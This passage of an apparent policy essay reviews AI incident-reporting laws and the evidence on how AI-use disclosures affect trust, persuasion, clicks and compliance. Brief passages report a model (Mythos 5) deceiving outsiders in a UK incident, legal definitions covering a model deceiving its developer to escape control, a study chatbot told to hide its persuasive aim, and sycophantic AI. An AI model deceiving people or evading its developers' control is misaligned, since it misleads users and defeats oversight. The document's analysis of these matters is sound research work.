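| New York's RAISE Act | The same kinds of incident as SB 53 | 72 hours | Much the same as SB 53 |
| OECD common framework | Incidents that caused harm | None, as it is voluntary | How people were using the system, how autonomous it was, and whether several systems interacted |
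| AI Incident Database | Alleged harm or near harm | None | Mainly what news reports and volunteers supply |

SB 53 also requires the date, a short description and the reasons the incident qualifies. A developer may well name the model in the description, but the law has no separate item for the model or its version, even though the developer knows both and could add them in seconds. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Sidhu and colleagues explain that the state amended it to adopt California's definition, replacing one that required at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in damage.

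The Digital Omnibus postponed the main rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Article 73 is in a different chapter of the Act, but it binds only providers of high-risk systems, so it will probably have little practical effect before those dates. It requires a provider to investigate an incident as well as report it, and to tell the authorities before changing the system in a way that could affect a later search for causes. This protects the replay, which is useless if the provider has already changed the system.

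If these three laws had applied to the UK incident, probably none would have covered it. Article 73 requires harm, and AISI found none. Most of California's definition also depends on harm. It includes a model that deceives its own developer to escape control, but Mythos 5 deceived outsiders. The AI Incident Database could accept the UK incident as a near miss, and the OECD would call it a hazard, its term for an event that could plausibly lead to an incident. Aviation investigators learn a great deal from near misses, but AI has no comparable system for collecting them.

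The missed damp would escape these laws too, because a chatbot that drafts survey reports is unlikely to count as high-risk.

The schemes don't agree on what to count, and any rate per million depends on that choice. AISI's case could be counted as one incident, 10 runs or 19 actions. Sidhu and colleagues list as an open problem whether a repeated failure counts once or many times.

Nobody appears to have published a count of how many recorded incidents name the model or its version. The AI Incident Database lists the alleged developer and deployer of each system, but Ezell and colleagues found that neither it nor the OECD's monitor holds the logs, system details or tool information needed to establish a cause. Both rely heavily on news stories, and a journalist who writes that "ChatGPT" gave dangerous advice may be unable to find out which version it was. The AI Incident Database also hosts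 several systems for classifying incidents, but nobody has applied any of them to all its entries.

Tracing an incident is difficult partly because people want incident reports to serve different purposes. Sidhu and colleagues point out that a report can aim to explain an incident or just flag it for investigation. A short form with the version, time and request number is enough to flag an incident, but explaining it requires the logs. The European Commission's approach fits this distinction well, because the Commission asks for a likely cause at first and the definitive cause in a final report.

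The people who notice a failure often don't work for the provider. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of cloud services for generative AI in which people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3% of incidents. People reporting a failure need an identifier to quote, such as the conversation ID that OpenAI's feedback form accepts and the company can match to its logs. The house buyer has no such identifier unless the surveying firm prints one on the report.

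## Whether people notice disclosures and act on them

A name or number printed on a survey report helps only the buyers who look at it. A line about AI on the cover protects a buyer only if the buyer notices it, understands it, trusts the report less because of it, and then acts, perhaps by paying for a second inspection. If half of the buyers who reach each step complete it, only one in 16 acts. Researchers have studied all four steps, but mostly with people who had agreed to read what they were shown.

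### Noticing

Some people miss a disclosure even when told to read it. In *Full Disclosure, Less Trust*, Prajod, Cools and colleagues (2026) had 40 people read short news articles, some with an AI disclosure at the top, and told them to read the disclosure before the article. In interviews, six of the 40 (15%) mentioned that they had not noticed or read it in at least one session. With so few people, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 29%.

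Almost everyone notices a label that is hard to avoid. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had 1,500 UK adults chat with a chatbot in the last week of July 2026, just before Article 50 began to apply. One group saw a card with an "AI-generated" label before the chat and a banner throughout it, and 97.8% of them recalled the label. Recall is an imperfect measure, because 29.5% of people shown no label also remembered one. But even if everyone who missed the label falsely remembered one at that rate, about 97% of the group must have noticed it.

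Outside experiments, AI-generated content often has no label for people to notice. *Unspectacular Feed* (LeeYouk, 2026) describes an audit of Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube by Rijsbosch and colleagues, who uploaded test files containing standard provenance signals. The platforms labelled only 61% of those files. Of the deepfakes that experts identified in the high-risk contexts the audit sampled, 33% had a platform label.

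A Content Credential takes more effort from viewers, because they usually have to open it. LeeYouk built a prototype feed in which creators could attach their source images, prompts and reasons for using AI, and mark the parts of a picture that AI had made. The 15 viewers who tried it consulted these records, but they had been asked to assess nine posts about the conflict between the United States and Iran, so the trial can't show how often someone scrolling at home would open one.

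### Understanding

The wording of a label affects how people interpret it. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues, 2025) summarises earlier research by Epstein and colleagues, in which people correctly connected "AI Generated" and "AI Manipulated" with AI content. People took "Deepfake" and "Manipulated" to mean that someone intended to mislead them. Gamage and colleagues later compared ten label designs. All ten led people to think that AI had generated or edited the content, but people trusted some designs more than others.

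People have more trouble working out how much AI did. Altay and Gilardi found in 2024 that people distrusted headlines labelled as AI-generated, even true ones, because they assumed that a machine had done everything without supervision. A vague label can instead leave people with no idea what to assume. Prajod and colleagues tested a disclosure stating that an AI tool had added "an extra layer to the editing process", and one participant doubted that their mother would know what this meant.

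*Designed by Journalists, but Is It for Readers* (Prajod, 2026) argues that disclosing AI use without saying what the AI did creates an information gap, so readers search the text for signs of AI. This effort is mostly wasted, because how mechanical or fluent a sentence sounds doesn't reliably show whether a person or AI wrote it.

A label can also be clear but give people no new information. In the chatbot experiment, 98% to 99% of participants in every group knew they had talked to an AI, including those who had seen no label. For them, the duty in Article 50(1) to tell people that they are dealing with AI would have made almost no difference. A label is more useful where people can't easily tell whether AI is involved, such as in a written message or a phone call with a convincing voice.

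### Believing

AI labels tend to make people doubt content slightly more. The study with the best sample is *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2025), which surveyed 3,861 randomly selected British adults in mid-2024. Everyone read an article about universal basic income, laid out like a BBC News page. For half of them, the article ended with an "AI" icon and a sentence stating that ChatGPT had generated the report.

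The label lowered ratings of the article's accuracy by 0.16 on a five-point scale, which is 4% of the scale's range. It lowered interest in learning more about the policy by about 3% of the range. It had no measurable effect on support for the policy or on general worry about misinformation.

In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) measured persuasion by asking 1,601 Americans for their views before and after they read a message. GPT-4o wrote all the messages, each arguing for one of four policies that few people had strong opinions about, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. The researchers told some participants that an expert AI model wrote the message, told others that a human policy expert wrote it, and told the rest nothing about who wrote it.

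Among participants who saw no label, 31% thought AI had written the message, 39% thought a person had, and the rest were unsure. So the AI label gave most people new information, and 94.6% of those who saw it believed it. The messages raised support by 9.7 points out of 100 on average, and the AI label changed this by 0.1 points compared with no label. The 95% confidence interval runs from −1.7 to 2.0 points, so a large effect from the label is very unlikely.

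The label didn't lower ratings of the message's accuracy in that study, although it had in Britain. One possible reason is that Gallegos and colleagues called the AI an expert, which is more flattering than most disclosures.

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested whether a disclosure with different content would do better. Their chatbot, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, argued for one of 60 policies on behalf of a campaign, and had instructions to hide that it was trying to persuade. It was the same for everyone. Only the disclosure varied:

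| Disclosure | Average shift towards the policy, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| None | 12.6 points |
| "AI-generated" label | 13.1 points |
| The same label, plus the chatbot's aim and instructions | 6.3 points |

The statistical test ruled out an effect of more than 3.7 points in either direction for the plain label. The fuller disclosure cut persuasion by about half, with an estimated reduction for all 60 policies. People who saw the fuller disclosure argued back more and rated the conversation as more manipulative. They also thought worse of the campaign's methods and favoured heavier penalties for the campaign.

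The fuller disclosure combined the position the chatbot would argue for, its method, and its instruction to conceal its aim. Any one of these could have caused most of the effect. Being told that someone meant to hide something from you is probably a good reason to resist, whatever they meant to hide.

However, more information doesn't always reduce an AI's influence. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) tested three labels on an AI that agreed too readily with its users. A basic AI disclosure did not measurably change people's perceptions. The other two labels, which warned explicitly about sycophancy, lowered trust slightly, by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations, and had little effect on how far people followed the AI's advice. Perhaps people can more easily ignore a warning about a general tendency than a statement of what this particular chatbot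 is about to argue.

Earlier findings were mixed. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the research, describes an experiment in which people judged arguments less persuasive when they believed AI had written them. In another, the label made little difference to messages matched to the reader's personality. The results may differ partly because researchers measured different things, since people can call an argument weak and still shift towards its conclusion. The Social Science Research Council (2026) reviewed the evidence on content labels and concluded that they lower credibility modestly on average, though the results vary widely. It advised against relying on labels alone.

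### One line or a paragraph

Prajod and colleagues ran one of the few studies that test whether readers respond differently to a bare statement of AI use than to one that also covers the process, the review and a contact.

ChatGPT produced two versions of each of six published news stories, three political and three about lifestyle. One version had small changes, and the other was largely AI-written. Each participant read four articles in each of three sessions. Nobody saw a disclosure in the first session. In the other two, one group saw one-line disclosures and the other saw detailed ones. The detailed disclosures described what AI had done, stated that human editors had reviewed the article, mentioned the outlet's commitment to transparency, and gave an email address for reporting errors.

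After each article, participants could spend a token to see its source. The researchers told them that tokens were limited, although they weren't. After each session, participants decided whether they would subscribe to the fictional outlet. These are the averages for the 34 people who remained once the researchers had excluded the six who missed a disclosure:

| | No disclosure | One line | Detailed |
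|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the article, out of 15 | 10.26 | 10.43 | 9.94 |
| Trust in the outlet, out of 15 | 9.91 | 10.31 | 9.89 |
| Sources checked per article | 0.31 | 0.42 | 0.46 |
| Would subscribe | 50% | 44% | 28% |

Readers liked the detailed version more than these figures suggest. When asked which they preferred, 22 chose the detailed disclosure, 11 chose the one-line version, and one said it depended on how much AI had done. Eight of the 11 suggested adding an option to open further details. About three people wanted even more detail, such as the name of the model or AI's share of each step.

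Prajod and colleagues offer only limited evidence for their conclusion that detailed disclosures reduce trust. Trust in the outlet was almost the same with a detailed disclosure as with none. Trust in the articles fell only for lifestyle stories, from 9.94 to 9.18, while political stories scored slightly higher with the detailed disclosure. The large fall in subscriptions comes from a small sample, since the 28% represents ten of 36 decisions made by 18 people. The fall was just short of statistical significance overall and was significant only for the largely AI-written articles.

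Because the session without disclosures always came first, its results may differ for reasons unrelated to AI. By the third session, people may have grown tired of the fictional outlet or more curious about the tokens. Eight participants mentioned spending a token because they had reached the last article. Checking sources also isn't a clear sign of distrust, since 22 people said they did it out of interest in the topic and 19 mentioned trust.

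The participants came from around a research institute's campus, and all had used AI tools before. They may have been better than most people at imagining what an AI had done to an article, and more willing to read about it.

The detailed disclosure also combined several elements whose effects the study can't separate. Readers may have disliked the description of the process, found the promise of human review unconvincing, or been put off by the corporate tone. For the lightly edited articles, the two disclosures described different amounts of AI use. The short one mentioned a final editing layer, while the long one listed structuring, language and suggestions for fact-checking. Some readers may therefore have reacted to hearing that AI had done more, rather than to the extra detail.

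Even so, the results suggest a problem with judging disclosures by whether they raise trust, because a disclosure could make an outlet easier to hold to account and still lose it subscribers. Participants saw the error-reporting address as a step towards accountability, and several missed having it in the short version.

### Clicking

The most quoted figure on what customers do when they see an AI label is a 31.5% fall in clicks on labelled ads. PPC Land's *AI ad labels cut click-through 31.5%* (2026) reports that the IAB, the advertising trade body, uses this figure in the August 2026 revision of its framework to argue against labelling every use of AI. The IAB accepts the loss of clicks where AI could mislead people. In other cases, it says, a label "penalizes advertisers without protecting consumers" (quoted in MediaPost's *IAB*, 2026).

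The figure comes from a study by Hyesoo Lee and Anindya Ghose of New York University's Stern School of Business, with Vilma Todri and Panagiotis Adamopoulos of Emory University. They compared human experts' ads with AI-modified versions and with ads made entirely by AI. According to NYU Stern's summary, *The AI Advertising Paradox*, the entirely AI-made ads got up to 19% more clicks than the experts' ads, and telling consumers about the AI cut clicks by 31.5%. The summary lists no funder, so it is unclear whether anyone with a stake in advertising paid for the study. Ghose is a senior consultant at the economic consultancy Compass Lexecon, according to the firm's *The Impact of Visual Generative AI on Advertising Effectiveness* (2025).

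The Decoder's *Telling consumers an ad is AI-generated cuts clicks by 31 percent* reports that the click figure comes from a field test with real ads. This makes it more persuasive than a survey, because viewers weren't trying to please a researcher. But the meaning of the 31.5% depends heavily on the baseline, which HackerNoon's *Surprising study reveals the right way to use visual AI in advertising* gives as the ads by human experts. NYU Stern's summary doesn't specify a baseline.

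Suppose the experts' ad gets 100 clicks and the unlabelled AI ad gets 119. If the baseline is the experts' ad, the labelled AI ad gets 68.5 clicks, so the label reduces the AI ad's clicks by 42%. If the baseline is the unlabelled AI ad, the labelled one gets 81.5 clicks, so an advertiser who switched from human designers to labelled AI would lose only 18.5% of their clicks.

The test was also fairly small for its purpose. Dataiads' *AI Advertising Effectiveness 2025* (2025) reports 105,999 impressions, or times an ad appeared on someone's screen. People rarely click on display ads. *AI Disguise*, a much larger study, covered more than 16 billion impressions and 116 million clicks, a rate of about 0.7%. At that rate, the field test would have produced about 770 clicks across all versions of the ads. A sizeable fall could still show up in so few clicks, but they are too few to support a figure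 as precise as 31.5%.

MediaCat UK reported on an analysis of eight studies, some with data from Meta, in which disclosures also lowered click-through rates, by 2.23 percentage points. An ordinary display ad with a 0.7% click rate can't lose that much, so the figure must come from settings where people clicked far more often. It therefore neither confirms nor contradicts the 31.5%. According to the analysis, people turned away because they took the ads to be low-effort and assumed that the product was poor too. The effect was stronger for handmade goods and weaker when the ad stressed the efficiency of machines.

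Some of the lost clicks may therefore reflect a real preference, and others a wrong guess about the product. A shopper who wants handmade pottery but skips the ad to avoid supporting AI advertising has used the label well, while one who skips it because the AI-generated background suggests the pots are badly made has drawn a false conclusion. Both count as lost clicks, and the click rate doesn't show whether either person later bought a pot.

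People also react to signs of AI when there is no label. In *AI Disguise*, ads with AI-generated images got more clicks than ads with human-made ones, but only if the images did not look like AI. PPC Land cites a survey of 3,000 American adults by Raptive, an advertising company, in which trust nearly halved when readers suspected that AI had made the content. So a label probably hurts an advertiser most when viewers would otherwise mistake the AI image for a photograph, which is also when they need the label to know that AI was used.

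A label can put people off clicking on an ad but not make a political message less persuasive. This may be because people can ignore an ad, whereas participants in the persuasion experiments had to read the message or take part in the chat. A label may therefore lead some people not to engage, but do little to protect those who do engage from being persuaded. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr acknowledge that their experiment can't show whether a disclosure would stop people from engaging in the first place.

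### Undeserved trust in what has no label

When some items have a warning, people may conclude that the rest have passed a check. Pennycook and colleagues called this the implied truth effect after finding it with fact-checking labels on news. It persists even when researchers explain the labelling policy to participants, according to *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026).

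Höltervennhoff and colleagues looked for a similar effect with AI labels. They showed posts to 1,354 people in the United States and the EU. Each post combined a true or false claim with an AI-generated or human-made image. One group saw no labels, another saw correct labels on the AI images, and a third saw labels that were sometimes wrong. The table compares the two groups that saw labels with the group that didn't.

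| Post | What happened when labels were in use |
|---|---|
| False claim, AI image | More people correctly rejected it |
| True claim, AI image | Fewer people believed it |
| False claim, human-made image | Fewer people rejected it |
| True claim, human-made image | No measurable change |

Participants seem to have read the label as saying whether the claim was true, although it describes only the picture. This helped with false claims that had AI images, which people judged correctly 84.9% of the time with a label and 82.1% without one. It made people less accurate in the second and third rows.

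To add up the gains and losses, the researchers used a measure of how well people tell true claims from false ones:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

The score is z(H) − z(F), where H is the share of true claims a person accepts, F is the share of false claims they accept, and z converts each share into standard deviations on a bell curve. Someone who accepts true and false claims equally often scores zero. The average was 0.47 without labels and 0.41 with them, so labels made people slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones. For someone who doesn't lean towards either answer, that is a drop from 59.3% to 58.1% of claims judged correctly. The result only just reached statistical significance, so the labels may have done no overall harm, but they clearly didn't bring the benefit legislators hope for.

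A missing label is some evidence that a picture is real. If half the realistic pictures in a feed come from AI and the platform labels 61% of those, a picture without a label has a 28% chance of coming from AI, down from 50%. People go wrong when they conclude that an unlabeled picture can't be from AI, or that a real photograph makes its caption true, since a genuine picture of last year's flood can illustrate a false story about this year's.

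The IAB's framework also mentions the implied truth effect, according to PPC Land. But the effect is in tension with the IAB's case for labelling less. If people trust unlabelled content because other content has labels, exempting more AI content from labels would lead them to trust more of it.

### Getting used to labels

The IAB also argues that people stop responding to labels they see all the time (habituation). Caroline Giegerich, who led the IAB's working group, said that labelling everything "teaches consumers to ignore labels". This is plausible, and six participants in Prajod and colleagues' study expected readers to skip detailed disclosures. Some compared them with the cookie notices that people accept without reading. But these are predictions about other people's behaviour. The experiments described so far mostly lasted minutes, and Rauchfleisch and Jungherr list repeated exposure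 among the things they didn't test.

The closest evidence comes from computer security. In 2015, Anderson and colleagues scanned people's brains while they looked at repeated security warnings, and found that activity in the areas that process vision dropped sharply by the second viewing. Warnings that changed appearance held attention longer. If AI labels work the same way, the consistent design of a standard icon such as the EU's makes it easier to ignore as well as easier to recognise.

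People might also keep noticing labels but stop minding them. Wang and colleagues gave half their sample a short explanation of generative AI and its use in journalism before the article. In this group, the label lowered perceived accuracy by roughly 0.08 points on the five-point scale, compared with 0.24 among those who hadn't read the explanation. The researchers suggest that the explanation made AI seem more normal. Reading an explanation isn't the same as seeing labels for months, but the result is tentative evidence that some of the distrust found in 2024 came from unfamiliarity.

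An older experiment suggests that distrust of AI-written text depends on the contrast with human-written text. Jakesch and colleagues showed people Airbnb host profiles, all written by humans, and presented some as AI-written. This lowered trust in those profiles only when participants believed they were seeing a mixture of AI-written and human-written ones. If nearly all profiles came to involve AI, the loss of trust might fade because the label would no longer distinguish one profile from another.

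Inattention and indifference call for different responses. A platform can address inattention by changing how a label looks or showing it less often. If people see the label and don't care, there may be nothing to fix, unless they have also stopped caring about the rare case that should worry them. Under the IAB's plan, advertisers run pilots in the framework's second six months, between February and August 2027, to measure whether people notice labels and how clicks change. A pilot would have to follow the same people over time to tell inattention from indifference.

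### Changing only what the disclosure names

None of these experiments compares disclosures that differ only in whether they name the model, the reviewer or the responsible organisation. Wang and colleagues came close by naming ChatGPT, but they acknowledge that people's opinions of ChatGPT may have affected the result, and suggest that future studies compare a named system with a generic label.

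Other details appear to matter. Prajod and colleagues cite Toff and Simon's finding that listing the sources behind an AI-generated article reduced the loss of trust. LeeYouk describes Li and Lu's experiment on AI-generated news images, in which people reacted better when the stated reason for using AI was to protect someone's privacy than when it was to save money. Together with the chatbot's disclosed instructions, these findings suggest that readers respond to information that helps them judge the content or the motives behind it. Most people can't judge either from a model name, though a reader who knew the model's record could.

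The evidence on naming a reviewer or organisation is weaker still. Participants in the news study valued being told that a person had approved the article, and two thought that who made the disclosure mattered more than what it contained. But the detailed disclosure mentioned human editors without naming any, and the outlet was fictional, so readers had no reputation to rely on.

Trust may be the wrong outcome to measure, because a disclosure can help a house buyer without making them trust the surveying firm more. Prajod and colleagues gave readers an address for reporting errors but didn't test whether anyone would use it. A more useful experiment would put the same mistake in every copy of a report, vary only the name on the cover, and count how many readers reported the mistake to someone who could correct it.

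## How disclosure changes the conduct of those who disclose

Even if no house buyer reads the line about AI on the cover of a survey report, having to print it could make the surveying firm check its reports more carefully. In *Static Versus Dynamic Disclosures* (2013), the legal scholar Richard Craswell distinguished static disclosures, which help people choose among existing products, from dynamic ones, which lead sellers to improve their products. Experiments on whether readers notice and believe AI labels test only the static kind.

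### The case for mandated disclosure and the case against

Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil compared 18 disclosure schemes in *Full Disclosure* (2007). They concluded that a scheme works when users routinely consider the information in choices they are already making, and disclosers routinely notice and respond to changes in those choices. Diners see a hygiene grade in a restaurant window as they decide whether to go in, but few people see a table on a company's website while they are making a relevant choice. A scheme can also fail if a firm loses customers and can't tell why.

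Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider argued in *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014) that mandated disclosure fails so regularly that lawmakers should largely give it up. Disclosure works only if lawmakers pick the right facts, disclosers explain them, and people read, understand and use them. One disclosure might be manageable, but people face hundreds. Lawmakers keep adding more because a new disclosure costs the government almost nothing and annoys few voters.

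Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen tracked visitors to online software shops and found that only one or two shoppers in a thousand opened the licence agreement.

Careful readers can protect other customers if there are enough of them, because a seller usually can't tell them apart from the rest. Suppose a shop earns £10 from each customer and could earn £11 by adding a nasty clause. The clause is profitable unless more than one customer in 11 reads it and leaves, so one in a thousand is far too few.

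Journalists, insurers, campaigners and regulators read disclosures on other people's behalf. Disclosers may also change their conduct before anyone reads the disclosure. Loewenstein, Sunstein and Golman called this the "telltale heart effect" in 2014, after the Edgar Allan Poe story in which a murderer gives himself away. When the United States required food labels to list trans fats in 2006, many manufacturers changed their recipes, which helped even people who never look at labels.

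Disclosure can also make the discloser behave worse. In an experiment that Cain, Loewenstein and Moore published in 2005, advisers helped other people guess the value of a jar of coins, and some advisers earned more if the guess was too high. Those advisers suggested an average value of about $20 when their conflict of interest was secret and about $24 when they had to disclose it. Perhaps they felt the warning entitled them to exaggerate. A surveying firm that has warned buyers about AI might similarly feel less need to check its work, though nobody appears to have tested this.

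### Restaurant grades and toxic chemicals

In January 1998 Los Angeles County introduced cards for restaurant windows showing an A, B or C grade from the latest hygiene inspection. Ginger Jin and Phillip Leslie found in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003) that inspection scores rose by about 5%, restaurants' revenue became more sensitive to their hygiene, and hospital admissions for foodborne illness fell by 20%. The cards became perhaps the most cited success in the literature on disclosure.

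Later research has undermined the finding that the grade cards reduced illness. In *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (2019), Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader pointed out that California's largest salmonella outbreak had hit the south of the state shortly before grading began, so illness was likely to fall afterwards with or without the cards. Illness fell similarly in other Southern California counties, which had not changed their grading.

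The rise in scores is also hard to interpret, because inspectors can be generous to a restaurant that is one point short of an A. Ho found in 2012 that nearly every restaurant had an A in San Diego, which has graded restaurants for much longer. So the Los Angeles study is decent evidence that restaurants and diners responded to the grade, but poor evidence that fewer people fell ill.

The Toxics Release Inventory is a register of industrial pollution that Congress created in 1986, after the gas leak at Bhopal in India. Factories above a certain size must report each year how many pounds of each listed chemical they release. James Hamilton found that the publicly traded companies he studied lost an average of $4.1 million in market value on the day the first figures came out in June 1989. Konar and Cohen found that the companies with the largest falls in share price later cut their emissions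 more than others in their industry. Monsanto's chief executive had promised to cut its toxic air emissions by 90% before the public saw any figures.

Reported releases fell by about 45% between 1988 and 1999. But other environmental laws were tightening over the same period, and many of the figures are the factories' own estimates. In 2006, De Marchi and Hamilton compared the reports with readings from government air monitors and found that large reported falls in lead and nitric acid did not appear in the readings. Lori Bennear calculated that up to 40% of the reported decline in Massachusetts could have come from factories that dropped below the threshold and no longer had to report.

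For all these problems, both schemes gave people something they could use, which a general statement about AI does not.

| Disclosure | Comparable measure | Named firm | Someone able to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hygiene grade | A score, shown as a letter | The restaurant, at its own door | Diners, and inspectors who can close it |
| Toxics Release Inventory | Pounds of each chemical per year | The factory and its owner | Investors, journalists, campaigners and regulators |
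| "Prepared with the help of AI" on a survey report | None | The firm, if its name is on the report | The buyer, who could pay for a second survey |

Leaving out how much a firm checked the AI's work matters most for the firm's conduct. A surveying firm that checks every line of an AI draft prints the same disclosure as one that checks nothing. It can improve its label only by using less AI or keeping quiet about it, whereas a restaurant can earn a better grade by cleaning its kitchen.

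### The disclosure penalty

People are tempted not to disclose their AI use because admitting it makes others trust them less. *The transparency dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) reports 13 experiments, and in every one, people and organisations that disclosed AI use were trusted less than those that did not. The experiments had over 5,000 participants, according to *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025). Students trusted a professor 16% less after learning that AI had helped with grading. Investors trusted a firm 18% less when its advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted a graphic designer 20% less when the designer disclosed it.

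Familiarity with AI did not remove the trust penalty, although the penalty was smaller among people who liked technology or thought AI was accurate. Glessmer (2025), an academic who blogs about teaching, noted from the paper that participants trusted an AI agent doing a task alone more than a person who used AI for the same task. Distrust of machines therefore does not fully explain the penalty. Schilke and Reimann attribute it to a feeling that the person has broken an unwritten rule about doing one's own work.

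In *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?*, Schilke and Reimann (2026) had 94 people imagine working at a warehouse and read a letter from the managing director dismissing a colleague. Half saw that ChatGPT had drafted the letter, while the others saw only a loading symbol. Average trust in the director was 2.38 with the disclosure and 2.81 without it, a difference of 0.46 standard deviations. With so few people, the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from 0.04 to 0.82 points. Participants who saw the disclosure found the director's methods less typical, and seemed to conclude from this that he was less committed and less authentic. People particularly expect a human to take trouble over a dismissal, so the loss of trust may be smaller for a delivery schedule.

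Disclosing AI use also draws a penalty in creative work. *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty* (2026) reports 16 experiments from March 2023 to June 2024. In one, 1,572 people read prize-winning stories from 2018 to 2022, which were presumably written without AI. Telling readers that AI wrote a story lowered its appeal by 0.39 points, and so did telling them that a person wrote it with AI. Every group read the same stories, so worse writing can't explain the penalty.

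Established artists may not get the benefit of the doubt when they disclose AI use. Joel Carnevale, Anand Benegal and Lynne Vincent found that people judged creators who disclosed it more harshly whatever their existing reputation, according to FIU's *AI may boost productivity — but it can hurt a creator’s reputation* (2026).

Most of this evidence comes from strangers reacting to a single disclosure. A client who has worked with the same surveyor for ten years may care much less or feel more betrayed.

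### When silence pays

A self-interested person will stay silent about AI when

D > p × C

where D is the penalty for disclosing, p the chance of being caught after staying silent, and C the cost of being caught. Suppose disclosure would cost a designer 20% of clients' trust and exposure would cost 40%. Silence then pays whenever the chance of exposure is below one half.

The 40% is invented, but exposure does seem to reduce trust more than disclosure does. In Schilke and Reimann's 2025 experiments, trust fell furthest when a third party revealed the AI use. *The disclosure dilemma* (Long, 2025) found a similar pattern in a study of public health messages with 1,500 people. Disclosing AI at the start made the message less credible, and people retained 17% less of the information. Revealing it afterwards substantially damaged trust in the source. However, participants did not suspect AI in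 professional-quality messages that had no disclosure. If p is close to zero, even a large C gives people little reason to disclose.

The inequality leaves out conscience, which keeps some people honest even when honesty hurts them. It also assumes that one person bears the whole penalty. *AI and the research assistant* (2026), on economics working papers, presents a model in which co-authors share the stigma of disclosing but each bears the full personal burden of staying silent. Larger teams should therefore disclose more readily, but they didn't. Single authors disclosed AI use more often in the raw data, and team size made no significant difference among papers by the same economist. This is a weak test because the disclosures came from only about four effective sources, but it offers no support for the idea that sharing the blame makes people more open.

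### Research papers that don't mention AI

Many academic journals require authors to disclose AI use, but few check whether they do. He and Bu (2025), in *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge*, found that about 70% of 5,114 leading journals had AI policies, nearly all of which required authors to disclose AI use. They then searched the full text of 75,172 papers published since 2023 and found that only 76, about one in a thousand, disclosed using AI for writing.

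The disclosure rate had risen to 0.43% by the first quarter of 2025. He and Bu estimated that for every paper that disclosed AI use, about 40 showed signs of it. This ratio compares an estimated share of AI content with a share of papers, so it only roughly indicates the gap and can't be used to count papers with undisclosed AI use. Detectors can also mistake formulaic or non-native English for AI writing.

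Not every author who leaves out a disclosure is breaking a rule. Some journals exempt grammar correction, and the method can't distinguish that from a chatbot writing a section. He and Bu looked for disclosures in the methods and acknowledgements, but a few journals collect them in cover letters or submission forms. Some policies may also have been too new to affect papers already in progress. Even with generous allowances for all this, the 0.43% figure is hard to reconcile with widespread compliance.

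The policies seem to have made little difference. AI use grew at about the same rate in journals with and without them. About 70% of journals had a policy, and about two-thirds of the papers that disclosed AI use appeared in those journals, which is roughly what one would expect if policies had no effect. He and Bu suggest, more hopefully, that the rising disclosure rate may show policies slowly guiding some authors towards openness.

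Fear of the penalty is one likely reason for the silence. *The Journal of Prompt-Engineered (Moral) Philosophy* (2025) points out that a disclosure stays attached to a paper through every citation and career review, so the penalty is greatest for the work that matters most. The same essay describes milder forms of evasion that don't require lying. An author who explored an argument with a chatbot and then rewrote everything may come to think of the chatbot as mere scaffolding. Another may disclose "minimal editorial support", which satisfies the rule but leaves readers to guess what the AI did.

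### Hiring software in New York

New York City's Local Law 144 looks much more like the hygiene grades, because it provides a comparable measure and a named firm. Since July 2023, employers that rely heavily on software to screen candidates have had to hire an independent auditor each year, post a summary of the results and notify candidates. The audit reports an impact ratio, one group's selection rate divided by that of the most selected group. American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign.

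In late 2023, 155 students searched for these disclosures as job seekers would, spending up to half an hour on each employer. *Null Compliance* (2024) reports that of 391 employers, 18 had posted audits and 13 had posted notices. Of the 267 with jobs open in the city, 14 had posted audits and 12 had posted notices.

The other employers were not necessarily breaking the law. It covers software only if its output is the sole basis for a decision, counts for more than any other factor or overrules other conclusions. Employers judge for themselves whether their software meets this test. Of the 26 that answered the researchers, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Others may have sent notices by email or used no such software. An outsider can't distinguish these cases from defiance of the law, and the paper's title refers to this difficulty.

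Some employers probably withheld their audits deliberately, though. Several auditors said that clients had paid for an audit of software the law covered and then declined to post the audit. Only nine of the 386 ratios in the published audits were below 0.8, although auditors interviewed for a companion study thought many tools on the market would fall short. One employer had taken down an audit with ratios below 0.8 before the students began looking.

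The inequality explains why a lawyer might advise this. A bad ratio on a website gives evidence to anyone who wants to sue for discrimination, while the fine for not posting is at most $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year for a single continuing violation. The chance of being caught was also low. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the city identified one problem in the 32 cases it reviewed, while a state audit in December 2025 found at least 17 in the same cases. If the city's one problem was among the 17, its review caught about 6% of them, and even the maximum fine would have an expected cost of about $32,000 a year for an employer under review. Complaints also posed little threat, because the city's hotline misrouted 75% of the auditors' test calls.

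The law lacked someone able to act on a missing notice. It created no central register and gave candidates no right to sue over one. The city has since agreed to most of the auditors' recommendations, which may make detection more likely.

The law did change some conduct. One employer told the researchers that it used such software elsewhere but had stopped using it for New York jobs to comply. Whether this helped candidates is unknown, because nobody has to publish an impact ratio for human recruiters.

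### Whether a different disclosure would cost less

If the penalty for admitting AI use keeps people silent, a disclosure that names a reviewer or a responsible party might work better. Schilke and Reimann tried softer wording, such as that a person had reviewed the AI's output or that AI had only proofread the text, and trust still fell compared with saying nothing. Mentioning human review could still lose less trust than a bare admission of AI use.

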